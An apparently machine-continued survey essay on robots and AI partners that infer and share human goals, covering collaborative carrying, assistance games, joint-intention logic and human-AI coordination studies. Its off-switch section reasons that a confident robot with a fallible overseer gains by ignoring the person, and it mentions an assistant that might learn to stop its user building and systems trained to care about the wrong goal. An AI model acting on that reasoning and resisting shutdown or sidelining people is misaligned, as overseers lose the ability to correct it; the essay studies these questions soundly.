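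The container weighed less than 4 kg, so one person could have carried it alone. Yang and Mavrogiannis also didn't ask users how the robot felt to work with, and Allen's results suggest that a shorter trip doesn't necessarily feel more fluent. PROACT's average acceleration was 67% higher than with compliance alone, which might lower users' ratings, since Allen's participants tended to give lower ratings when the board accelerated harder. A larger study of users' impressions is under way.

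A more basic limit is that the robot is given the route from the start. A path planner would generally supply it, but in these trials the route was always the same. The network predicts how two people would move along that route, including where they would slow down or begin to turn, but not where the person wants to go. In the example of the table and two doors, someone would first have to tell the robot to use the left door.

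If someone told the robot the wrong door, it would help in the wrong direction. If the network predicted a speed of 0.5 metres per second, the person would have to pull back with 12.5 newtons to stop the robot, at least until the network took account of the table slowing down. The prediction can still be useful, because people who have agreed on a destination still have to coordinate how they get there. But the robot doesn't infer the goal, which is what the two-doors case was meant to test.

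### Humanoids that carry

Humanoid robots have to keep their balance while somebody else pulls on what they are holding. *COLA* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that does this without cameras or force sensors while it carries boxes, carts and stretchers by following a person's push. The robot compares each joint's commanded position with its actual position, and a gap between the two suggests that something is pushing or pulling.

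The researchers trained the controller in simulation, where a moving support at the other end of the object stood in for the person. The first version had access to the object's exact position and speed. A second version learned to imitate the first using only information from the robot's own body. In a simulated test, the robot began to follow pushes on its hands at about 15 newtons and responded to weaker ones only by adjusting its balance. The real robot tends to follow someone who pulls its hand but stay in place if they push its torso. It can also keep moving in the direction of a push after the push ends, which a purely compliant robot can't do.

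The robot can follow or lead, and in both modes it receives a velocity command. The operator sets the command to zero to make it follow, or supplies a direction and speed to make it lead. When the robot leads, it is therefore carrying out the operator's instruction and has not decided where to go. In a survey, 23 people gave it 3.96 out of 5 for smoothness, compared with 3.09 for the better of two alternatives, but they were rating videos and had not carried anything with it.

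Robots like this one start with the object already in their hands. In *COACT*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to do the whole job, from grasping an object on the floor to putting it down and letting go. It succeeded in 92 of 120 real-world trials with three human partners, carrying boxes, a bucket and small desks.

The robot also adjusts how much weight it takes. In simulation, the researchers varied how much of the load the partner supported. As the partner took more, the robot's share fell from about half to between 30% and 38%. The robot had no measurement of the partner's force and responded only to how the object moved and to the state of its own body. The simulated robot, which had learned with a partner, completed 84% of its carries, compared with 56% for a version that trained and worked without a partner's help.

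However, the robot was following a script. In each trial, it tracked one person's part in a motion that the researchers had adapted from a recording of two people, while its human partner performed the other part. A script doesn't rule out a shared intention, since Searle's dancers also follow a choreography. But the dancers follow it because they intend to perform the piece together, and they could stop if one of them fell. Xia and colleagues leave for future work a robot that infers what its partner wants and responds when that changes.

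### Negotiating, proposing and signalling

These robots share the load and adjust continuously to their partner, and PROACT also anticipates what a pair will do next. Unlike the people on the hidden elastic band, each robot and its partner direct their movements toward bringing one object to one place. Each pair probably has a collective goal in Butterfill's sense, but most of the robots can't bargain over conflicting plans the way partners do in Bratman's account.

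Researchers have made some progress on bargaining. *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2025), an earlier paper by the creators of PROACT, describes a robot that negotiates with a person over how to carry an object past an obstacle. The robot estimates from their combined movements which side they will pass on, and it influences the choice by how it moves the object. The researchers tested it with 24 people. Neither party is the leader, so the robot does more than yield or follow a script. But the two negotiate only the route to a destination that is already fixed. In PROACT, Yang and Mavrogiannis assume that the person and robot have agreed on their objective before they start, and name negotiation as future work.

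None of these robots can propose a different destination. If a robot's sensors showed that the left-hand door was locked and its planner switched to the right-hand door, the robot would just start pulling right. The person would feel the tug but couldn't tell whether the robot had a good reason, had misread the room or was malfunctioning. Jensen and colleagues suggest that robots with better information might one day try to persuade a partner to take another route. Pulling harder would be a poor way to do this, because a pull works as a proposal only if the person can recognize it as one and refuse it, and the robot responds to the refusal.

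Whether these robots signal to their partners is harder to judge. Allen's robot led blindfolded people along a path that only the robot had, and PROACT's early turns let the person feel which way the robot is going. But Allen's robot would have moved the same way if nobody had been holding the board. A robot that signals should move differently depending on what its partner already knows, for example by exaggerating the start of a turn for someone who can't see the route.

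People may signal less when they think their partner already knows the task. In Jensen's study, most pairs kept the board straight during a sideways move when they could see and talk. Three of the four worst exceptions came on the third repetition of the task. Jensen and colleagues suggest that these leaders assumed the follower knew the routine by then and left out signals the follower still needed. Researchers could test whether a robot does the same by giving it the destination and pairing it with some people who know the route and some who don't.

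## Formal models of inferring and sharing a partner's goal

In most of the carrying experiments, somebody either gave the robot its route or pushed it along. Working out where a partner wants to go is a separate problem, and researchers have built several kinds of mathematical models for it. Some only estimate the partner's goal. Others describe how to help a person whose goal is uncertain, and a few are attempts to define what it takes for two agents to intend something together.

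### Which door does the person want?

The robot can treat each of the person's movements as evidence. It starts with a probability for each possible goal *g*, written P(*g*). It also needs to know how likely the person would be to take an action *a* if *g* were the goal, written P(*a* | *g*). When it sees the action, it updates by Bayes' rule:

P(*g* | *a*) = P(*a* | *g*) × P(*g*) ÷ Σ P(*a* | *g′*) × P(*g′*)

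The sum runs over every goal the robot is considering. To fill in P(*a* | *g*), many models assume that the person is noisily rational, which means that they usually choose good actions and make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones:

P(*a* | *g*) ∝ exp(β × *Q*(*a*, *g*))

*Q* measures how good the action is for somebody with that goal, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the best action. If β is zero, the person acts at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best action.

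Suppose the person tugs the table left or right at each step. Someone heading for the left door tugs left 80% of the time. Someone heading for the right door also tugs left 30% of the time, perhaps to get round a chair. The robot starts out thinking the doors equally likely, and then feels two tugs to the left:

- After the first tug, the probability of the left door is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.73.
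- After the second, it is 0.8 × 0.73 ÷ (0.8 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27) ≈ 0.88.

These numbers depend on β. If the robot doubled β, it would be 86% sure after a single tug, which would be too confident if the person were clumsier than the doubled β implies. The calculation also treats each tug as independent evidence. If both tugs happened because the person was stepping over the same rug, the second should hardly count.

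The same method works for social goals. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues) uses it to model how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another that is trying to climb a hill or open a box. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) adds speech as evidence. One member of a team may give another instructions about their shared plan, and the model infers the team's goal from both what the members do and what they say.

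However, the robot's 88% estimate is only a private belief about its partner. The person can't tell whether the robot has inferred their goal, so neither can yet rely on the other to turn left.

### Helping someone whose goal is uncertain

An assistance game gives the robot a reason to use its estimate on the person's behalf, because both players are scored by the person's standard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formally define this standard as a reward function that depends on θ, which represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, but both players know the initial probability of each possible value. The game also has a set of possible world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule for how those actions change the state. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total reward.

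In the game, the robot always aims to get the person what they want, and it learns about θ in order to do that. This differs from copying the person's goal. If the person wants coffee, the robot should help them get it rather than want coffee for itself.

The person therefore has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person can make two items of stationery, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that took this at face value would conclude that the person preferred staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.90. If the person makes one of each instead, their own work is worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 46.92 to 51.

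A robot that doesn't expect such teaching may be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* illustrates this with a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. Two blocks are already in place. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but suppose the robot initially gives A only a 20% probability of being the goal.

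If the person puts a block at the side, the robot's model says that someone who wanted A would certainly do this, while someone who wanted B would do it half the time. The robot's belief in A therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33. B is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes B. If the person starts by putting a block on top, the robot puts the last one at the side, which also completes B. The person has no move that leads to A, and the same holds for any starting belief in A below a third.

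The proposed robot expects the person to consider how it will read their moves. Someone who wanted B could make that clear by putting a block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean A. It can now build either shape, whatever it believed at the start. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that a single round of this reasoning is enough if each goal has its own signal and sending a signal doesn't lower the person's reward. In general, assistance games are too hard to solve exactly while a robot is working.

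Critics have objected that such a robot relies on the person trying to teach it. The paper replies that the robot responds more to the person, and so gives them more control, whether or not they are trying to teach it. In the block example, this seems partly right. A person who wants B and gives no thought to the robot will put a block at the side half the time, and the robot will then build A. But that person can learn to put the block on top, whereas the person who wanted A could not have learned any way to get it from the first robot.

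### Why an uncertain robot would let a person stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that can take an action, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot is about to swing the table left. This is worth 10 to the person if they want the left door. If they don't, the table hits the frame, which is worth −20 to them. Switching off is worth 0. The numbers below show the average value of going ahead and of asking first, as the person's tugs make the robot more confident.

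| Tugs to the left | Probability of the left door | Go ahead | Ask a person who never errs | Ask a person who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 1.82 | 7.27 | 6.00 |
| Two | 88% | 6.30 | 8.77 | 7.64 |
| Three | 95% | 8.50 | 9.50 | 8.45 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could turn out either good or bad for the person. The person allows the action when it would help and stops it when it would do harm. Asking works because the robot treats the person's decision as information. If it regarded the off switch as a random event, it would have no reason to wait.

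The advantage of asking shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and it can disappear if the person sometimes errs. In the last row, the robot's expected outcome is slightly better if it ignores the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right, since it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. Their more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, has the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability.

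*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a robot that has to estimate the person's preferences from what they communicate. It proves that when people have limited rationality, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper therefore warns against building AI systems on machine-learning models that don't account for their own uncertainty. But uncertainty isn't sufficient, because the robot in the last row goes ahead despite a 5% doubt.

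The robot defers to its partner only while it expects to learn something. This differs from what Gilbert thinks partners owe each other. On her account, Queenie can't overrule Rom just because she is confident she knows what he wants.

### Sharing the effort

Some models deal with force instead of goals. *Differential Game Theory for Versatile Physical Human–Robot Interaction* (Li, Carboni and colleagues, 2019) treats moving an object together as a game played continuously over time. Each partner acts to reduce both movement error and effort. The robot uses the interaction to estimate how the person corrects errors, then calculates its best response.

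A simplified version with no movement shows how this divides the work. Suppose the table needs a push of 12 newtons. Each partner tries to minimize *q* × (shortfall)² + (own force)², where *q* is how much that partner cares about the shortfall. Each partner's best response is to push with a force of *q* × shortfall. If *q* is 1 for both, each pushes with 4 newtons and they fall 4 short. If the person gets tired and their *q* drops to 0.5, their push falls to 2.4 newtons and the robot's rises to 4.8 without anyone telling it to do more.

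Both partners in this game already know where the table is going. Their strategies are in equilibrium, but so are those of both pairs in Bratman's example, the strangers and the friends, so equilibrium alone doesn't show that partners share an intention. A robot could use the same mathematics to resist its partner if a designer gave it a different target.

### Joint goals and the duty to tell

Computer scientists tried to define joint intention long before assistance games. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, start with two drivers in a convoy. One leads until the other recognizes the way home. Suppose each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. If the leader realizes that she doesn't know the way, this arrangement still allows her to speed off and leave the follower puzzled.

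The arrangement can fail even if both drivers are considerate. When the leader makes a turn, the follower may wonder if she has given up leading him. If he pulls over with engine trouble, she may drive on, concluding that he now knows his way. Even if neither driver misreads the other, each may worry about being misread.

To fix this, Levesque and colleagues start with one agent's commitment to a goal. The agent believes that the goal hasn't been achieved, and keeps wanting it achieved until it believes that the goal has been reached, is impossible, or has lost its point. A joint commitment can't be defined just by replacing "believes" with "mutually believe" throughout, because the joint goal would then end as soon as one partner privately learned that it was impossible. That partner would have to give up the goal before the other knew why.

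Their solution is a "weak goal". An agent has a weak goal if one of these is true:

- It wants the goal achieved.
- It believes the goal has been achieved, and wants both partners to know this.
- It believes the goal is impossible, and wants both partners to know this.

Two agents have a joint persistent goal if they mutually believe that the goal isn't yet achieved and that they both want it. They must also keep mutually believing that each has at least the weak goal, until they mutually believe that the goal has been reached, is impossible, or is no longer relevant.

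If a robot carrying the table with this kind of goal found the left door locked, it would stop trying to go left and try to tell the person. The person could therefore count on the robot either to keep working or to say why it had stopped. Levesque and colleagues think this explains why people say "OK" and "uh-huh" so often when they work together. They think it also explains why it would be strange to sign a contract that required someone merely to think about something, since that person couldn't show the other party that they had done it.

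The rule for leaving falls between Gilbert's and Bratman's. A partner who finds the goal impossible must give notice but doesn't need permission. If the goal has merely become pointless, both partners must believe this, which amounts to an agreement to stop. But the definition covers only what the partners want and believe, not whether a partner who leaves silently has wronged anybody.

Read strictly, the definition also gives an odd result for Gilbert's hikers. If Ned loses interest halfway up and tells nobody, he no longer has even the weak goal. The definition requires that goal to last until the partners agree it is over, so he and Olive never had a joint persistent goal, even when they set out. Gilbert and Bratman both think the hikers shared an intention at least until Ned changed his mind.

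To simplify the problem, Levesque and colleagues assume that partners can always reach mutual belief eventually, but they may not if communication breaks down. They also set no deadline for reaching it, so a robot could meet the definition even if it waited an hour to mention the locked door. Even an individual's commitment can fail because of bad timing. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot that drops each task when somebody gives it another. After one software update, it postpones everything until the last moment and reaches the shop after closing time. After another, it keeps to a schedule but can't rearrange it, so it spends three hours cleaning and its owner gets no dinner. The paper's logic attaches a time to each intended action and checks that the agent can still carry them all out, but it covers only a single agent.

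Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of SharedPlans, from the 1990s, describes in more detail how partners plan together. They distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. The person intends to lift one end of the table and also intends that the robot succeed in lifting the other, which gives the person a reason to help or at least keep out of its way. The partners also need a method they both accept, with somebody responsible for each step. They can begin before settling all of this, as when two people pick up a table while still discussing which door to use. The theory is close to Bratman's account, but although designers can use it to decide what a collaborator's plans should contain, it doesn't explain how to infer a silent partner's plans from a tug.

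### Imagining what "we" want

Partners can have the same goal and still fail to settle on the same plan. Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, model this problem with video games in which two players move around a grid. To cooperate, each player imagines a single group agent that controls them both and weighs their interests:

*U*(group) = *w* × *U*(first player) + (1 − *w*) × *U*(second player)

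Each player works out the plan the group agent would choose for both of them, then does their own part. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this plan with Bratman's meshing subplans because it covers both players.

Players can fail to coordinate even when each does their own part. Suppose the imaginary agent values both players going left and both going right equally. Each player's part is then to go left or right with equal probability. If they choose separately, they will clash in half their attempts. In the model, players gradually solve this by repeating joint moves that have worked before.

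They also learn whose interests count for more. In one game, one player has to walk around the other and earns 7 points while the other earns 9. If each expects the other to make the detour, they block each other. The players revise *w* after every round to fit what happened, so a player who refuses to make the detour tends to get the higher score in later rounds. This is a little like the bargaining Bratman describes, although neither player makes an offer that the other can accept or reject.

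The model also lets a player estimate whether the other is cooperating or competing. A robot with this ability could estimate not only where its partner is going, but also whether the partner's movements make sense as half of a joint plan or only as those of someone ignoring the robot.

Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, call this approach the "Imagined We". The "we" is something each partner imagines, not an extra mind, and their versions may differ. Communication aligns these versions. If someone at a table shouts "the glass!", you move the glass that is about to fall off your side. You know they don't mean the one nearest them, because they could have moved that one more easily themselves.

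Stacy and colleagues tested the Imagined We model in a simulated game in which only one of two partners knew which item they were looking for. That partner could walk to the item or name one of its features, such as "red" or "square". With nine items to choose from, any signal fitted at least two of them. Pairs using the Imagined We scored 71.5% of the best possible result. Pairs that reasoned only about language scored 3.7%, and pairs that reasoned only about who was better placed to fetch the item scored 19.4%. Both partners were simulated agents running the same model, which probably made them easier for each other to understand than a person would be.

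Partners can also come to share a goal without speaking. Stacy and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues (2020) in which agents settled on one of many goals by watching each other act. *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025) tested this in a game in which several hunters had to corner moving prey. It compared people and Imagined We agents with agents that had learned by trial and error to maximize a shared reward. Unlike the reward-sharing agents, the people and the Imagined We agents kept catching prey as the number of targets grew, because each team concentrated on one target. Mixed teams of people and Imagined We agents hunted about as well as teams of people.

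Players in an assistance game also share a reward, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave aside how the players choose between equally good pairs of strategies. The hunting game suggests this problem can be serious, although reward-sharing agents might do better with different training.

"Commitment" has a fairly weak meaning here. In a demonstration posted with *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting*, an Imagined We agent and one of its human teammates were chasing the same prey. Just as the other human joined them, the agent changed its estimate of what "we" were hunting and went after something else. It later rejoined them, and the team's aims converged. But it had left without telling its teammates, which violates a joint persistent goal as Levesque and colleagues define it.

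### From tables to open-ended tasks

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the assistance game as a general definition of the value alignment problem, but carrying a table suits this approach unusually well. There are few possible goals, and a tug reveals a mistake within a second or so. The person can hold the table back, wants to go through the same door throughout, and has nothing to gain by misleading the robot.

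Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the goals on the robot's list. Suppose the person wants to put the table down against the wall beside the left door, but that goal isn't on the list. After three tugs, the robot will be 95% sure that they want to go through the door. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* assumes that a robot would normally lose confidence and do nothing if it saw an action that fitted none of its goals. That safeguard wouldn't help here, because the tugs fit the wrong goal well. Defenders can reply that the list may be very long, and that trained assistants have coped with enormous numbers of goals in a building game. Still, somebody has to specify what kinds of goal belong on the list, which is much harder for "help me with my career" than for a building.

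A longer list would not solve a problem that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) raised in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They point out that behavior depends both on what people want and on how well they pursue it. A person who keeps tugging left may want the left door and be good at getting there, want the right door and be consistently bad at getting there, or want nothing and simply move that way. These explanations fit the behavior equally well, however long the robot watches.

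In the two-door calculation, the assumption that β is positive rules out the perverse explanation. If β had the same size but were negative, the person would tug left 20% of the time when heading for the left door and 70% when heading for the right. After one tug to the left, the robot would then put the left door at 22% instead of 73%. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that favoring simpler explanations doesn't solve this problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any. The robot needs an assumption about how people's behavior relates to what they want, and it can't infer this from the behavior alone.

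Defenders of goal inference can accept this result, since people also understand each other by assuming others are roughly sensible. The assumption is safe in the table example, where the experimenter chose the door and can check it. It is less safe when people make systematic mistakes. When someone keeps putting off saving for retirement, an assistant has to decide whether they prefer to spend the money now or are failing to do what they want. Asking would help, but the assistant would still need to decide how much weight to give the answer.

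Feedback is also slower and less reliable in open-ended tasks. A person feels at once when the table swings the wrong way, but may not find out for twenty years that a piece of financial advice was bad. Until then, they can judge only whether the advice sounds good. Less reliable feedback also weakens the case for deference. In the earlier example, a robot whose partner erred one time in ten stopped asking after the third tug. If the partner erred three times in ten, the robot would stop asking after the second. A capable system that knows its user is a poor judge of a question therefore has less reason to let the user stop it, and these are the cases where the user can't easily check its work.

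Stopping a machine also takes attention. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, model the step between a machine's proposal and what happens next, including who has authority and how closely the person is paying attention. If an AI system suggests crossing a bridge, an attentive person can accept or reject the suggestion. If the person is paying little attention, the suggestion may lapse and a fallback may take over. The framework lets designers specify this step, but it can't make anyone pay attention the way holding one end of a table does.

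The assistance game also treats θ as fixed. Suppose the person tugs left twice, changes their mind and tugs right twice. The robot still gives the left door a 37% chance, because it treats all four tugs as evidence about a single goal. A designer can fix this by letting the goal change over time. An assistant that influences the person's aims is harder to deal with. A robot can't easily make someone want the other door, but an assistant that people consult every day may affect what they want. The game doesn't specify whether the assistant should then serve the old aim or the new one.

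People may also have reasons to mislead the machine when it serves several of them. Suppose a robot adds up what each person says an option is worth to them and picks the option with the highest total. Ana says the left room is worth 4 to her, and the right room is worth 3 to Ben. Ben can get his way by claiming that it is worth 5. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to such cases. It also explores a partial remedy, in which people show their preferences by making real choices before the robot acts. To exaggerate convincingly, Ben would then have to choose worse options for himself.

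The machine might also have goals of its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast AI with the employees in economic models, who have their own desires. In AI, they write, misalignment comes entirely from the machine not knowing what the person wants, because designers who could state the correct reward function could program it in. This is true within the game, but real developers have to train a system to care about the person's reward, and it may end up caring about something else. Better inference would only make such a system better at predicting what people want.

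An open-ended assistant also has to decide whether to act at all, unlike the robot that is already holding the table. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, imagines a personal assistant that notices an urgent work alert, messages about a school event and a sign that its user hasn't moved for hours, and must decide which of these is worth an interruption. Ferreira proposes that such an assistant act under a standing mandate that the user can revoke, but the proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments. Inferring what the user wants would not establish that the user had authorized the assistant to do it.

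Tan Zhi-Xuan, who helped develop the model of goal inference from instructions, is one of the sharper critics of using it as a general approach to alignment. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor stand-in for human values. People may have values they can't rank on a single scale, and may still be working out what they want. The paper proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

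A hired mover already works in roughly this way. If a customer wants the table dragged across a neighbor's flower bed, a good mover understands this and still refuses. Defenders could reply that θ can include the neighbor's interests too, but then θ would no longer be something the customer knows and the robot can learn from the customer's tugs. Someone would have to decide how much the flower bed matters, and the neighbor would expect to be part of that decision.

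## Experiments with AI teammates in shared tasks

An AI system needs some idea of how people behave to infer what a partner wants, and that idea can be badly wrong if the system has practiced only with other AI systems. Researchers have tested this by giving a person and an AI system the same goal in a game, a simulated house or an office task.

### Habits that work only with a copy

In Overcooked, a cooking video game, two players share a small kitchen and earn points together for each soup they deliver. Both know the goal, so each only has to work out how the other will pursue it. Developers often train agents for such games by self-play, in which an agent practices with copies of itself. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues showed that agents trained this way do badly in Overcooked when their partner is a person.

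An agent that trains with a copy of itself has a partner that shares all its habits. If both keep to the left of the counter, they never collide, and they never learn that a stranger might keep to the right. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found private conventions like this in agents that had each practiced only with copies of themselves. When a cook was holding an onion just below a pot and facing left, some agents tended to walk left and others tended to turn to the pot. Either habit works with a partner who expects it.

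Human players have conventions too, and the card game Hanabi depends on them. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own, and together they build a stack of cards in each color, from 1 up to 5. To give a hint, a player names a color or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Suppose you know from hints that one of your cards is red or blue and numbered from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. After you rule out the cards you can see, eight possibilities remain and three of them would fit, so going only by the literal hints, playing the card has a 62.5% chance of failing. But your partner may have chosen that hint because the card fits.

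Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, compared how often plays failed with the failure rate predicted from the literal content of the hints. Human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted, which suggests that they also drew information from the choice of hint. For pairs of simulated rule-based agents, the difference was −0.6 points.

People with AI partners were in between, at 16.4 points, and their results depended on which AI they had. These figures come from games that an earlier team recorded with 228 people. When the AI gave informative hints without considering what the person would do with them, 34.4% of the person's plays failed. When the AI was one of two agents that chose hints by reasoning about intent, 14.4% failed, although the literal odds were much the same. The agents date from 2017, and two participants made more than half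 of the plays. A partner who simply hinted at playable cards would also produce a gap, so the measure doesn't prove that the players shared a convention.

Scores also don't always reflect what people care about in a partner. In a 2021 study cited by Fukushima and colleagues, Siu and colleagues found that people preferred Hanabi partners that followed hand-written rules to partners that had learned by trial and error, even though both scored about the same.

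Much newer language models can still misread each other's hints. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small Hanabi game between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT 5.2. GPT 5.2 held two 1s. An earlier hint had pointed to one of them, but that card was now useless because an identical one was on the table. Gemini hinted "1" again so that GPT 5.2 would play the other card. GPT 5.2 took the hint to mean that both cards were playable and chose the useless one, with only one life left. The two models had made different assumptions about a convention many human players follow, that every hinted card will eventually be playable.

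### Practicing for strangers

One remedy is to let an agent practice with many different partners. Zhang and colleagues first trained a group of agents by self-play in a wide range of computer-generated kitchens. They kept early, middle and late versions of each agent, so the group ranged from clumsy to skilled. They then trained a new agent to cook with all of them and to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner.

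In one trial, 73 people recruited online played a short game with each of six agents. A new agent scored higher with people than the other five, although four of the others had trained in the game's two kitchens and it had not. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. The researchers could read a partner's skill level from the agent's internal state, so the agent was tracking something about its partner.

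Practicing in varied kitchens alone was not enough to prepare agents for new partners. In a simpler simulated game, two agents could each go to one of two places and scored only when both chose the same one. Agents that had practiced with copies of themselves in many layouts coped with new layouts, but with a new partner in a new layout, they scored about half as much as agents that had practiced with varied partners.

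Another remedy is to train AI agents with a model of human behavior. Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained this way did better with imperfect human partners than agents trained by self-play, as Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*. Researchers also use such models in place of people in tests, which is inexpensive but can give misleading results. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) ranks Hanabi agents by how well they play with human-like stand-ins, and acknowledges that validating the stand-ins ultimately requires games with real people. When 40 people played Overcooked with AI partners for *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), they generally scored lower than pairs of AI agents did. The paper attributes this to differences in how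 much experience the people had.

### Helping to build an unknown house

In the trials described so far, the AI knew the goal. *AssistanceZero* reports a test in which the assistant had to infer it. The test was an assistance game set in Minecraft, where players build with blocks. The person could see a transparent blueprint of a house. The assistant saw only the blocks and what the person did with them, and the goal could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ structures.

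The assistant needed to practice with a simulated builder about as good at building as a person. In ten minutes, real people built 80% of a house on average. A simulated builder that had learned only to maximize its score built 99%, one that only imitated recordings of people built 41%, and one that combined imitation with planning built 75%. Assistants that practiced with the combined kind did best overall, and those that practiced with the score-maximizing kind did worst.

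Sixteen people then took part in the trial. After a practice round, each built the same house four more times, in varying order: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an AI that had learned to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. In a larger test with simulated builders, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179, while the imitator cut them only to 241.

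The assistant's response to corrections impressed participants. If they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others that were wrong for the same reason. It treated the correction as evidence about the whole house, so it could repair a misunderstanding without either side using words. However, the study was small and did not compare the assistant with one trained on human ratings, the method that assistance games are meant to replace.

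In an early attempt at training the assistant, the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks. They warn that such an assistant could learn to stop the person from building so that it could do more itself. A shared score removes that incentive, but it still depends only on the blocks, so an assistant that could finish the house alone would lose no points by excluding the person.

### A household robot that people work around

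In *PARTNR*, Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) tested language models as partners in simulated housework, such as moving dirty plates to the sink. The instructions stated the goal in plain words, so the robot only had to find the objects and keep track of what its partner had already done. The 129 participants worked alone, with another person who controlled the robot, or with a robot run by one of two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. One was a large, general model, and the other was a smaller model that ran 8.6 times faster and had been trained on examples of successful housework.

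| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Simulator steps | Robot's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| Person and large model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| Person and small model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

Working with another person sped up the task, but working with an AI partner made it slower than working alone. This difference does not appear in the completion rates because people made up for the robot's mistakes.

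Chang and colleagues blame poor coordination, but duplicated or useless work can't be the whole explanation, since 13% of actions were wasted with the small model and 15% when two people worked together. The robot's slow decisions may have mattered more. People finished sooner with the faster model, although its training on housework could also explain that. Slow decisions are a problem in other trials too. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tested Overcooked agents with 20 volunteers, but left out one that consulted a language model before every action because people would have waited too long.

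Llama 3.1 is far behind current models, so the delay might now be smaller or gone. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, ran 1,000 of the PARTNR tasks with four models, including the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. A second AI played the person, so the results don't show how well these models work with real people. They do show what kind of information about a partner is useful:

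- When agents could see what their partner was doing, every model wasted less effort.
- When agents in the same room pooled what they knew about where objects were, they finished in up to 25% fewer steps.
- When agents had to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own, success fell in 15 of 16 comparisons. They also mentioned their partner much more often in their reasoning, so talking about a partner is a poor sign of coordinating with one.

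This seems to conflict with Zhang's results, where removing prediction from the Overcooked agent made it worse with unfamiliar AI partners. But that agent had learned to predict over many games, and its predictions shaped which information it picked out. The language models had no such practice and had to write down a guess, which was often wrong and remained in the text they used to plan.

### Partners that talk

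Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, studied whether a person and a language model can develop a shared shorthand. Partners took turns describing one of ten abstract figures so that the other could pick it out, a goal both knew, and went through the set five times. The first experiment included 109 people, some paired with each other and some with OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or the model.

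| Pair | Correct at the start | Correct by the end | Words per description by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | 30 |

Human pairs soon settled on names like "the ice skater", while GPT-5 tended to list triangles and angles and often didn't adopt the short names people suggested. As in Overcooked, the AI did very well with a copy of itself and much worse with a person. But the two copies started out badly, so they must have developed their convention during the game.

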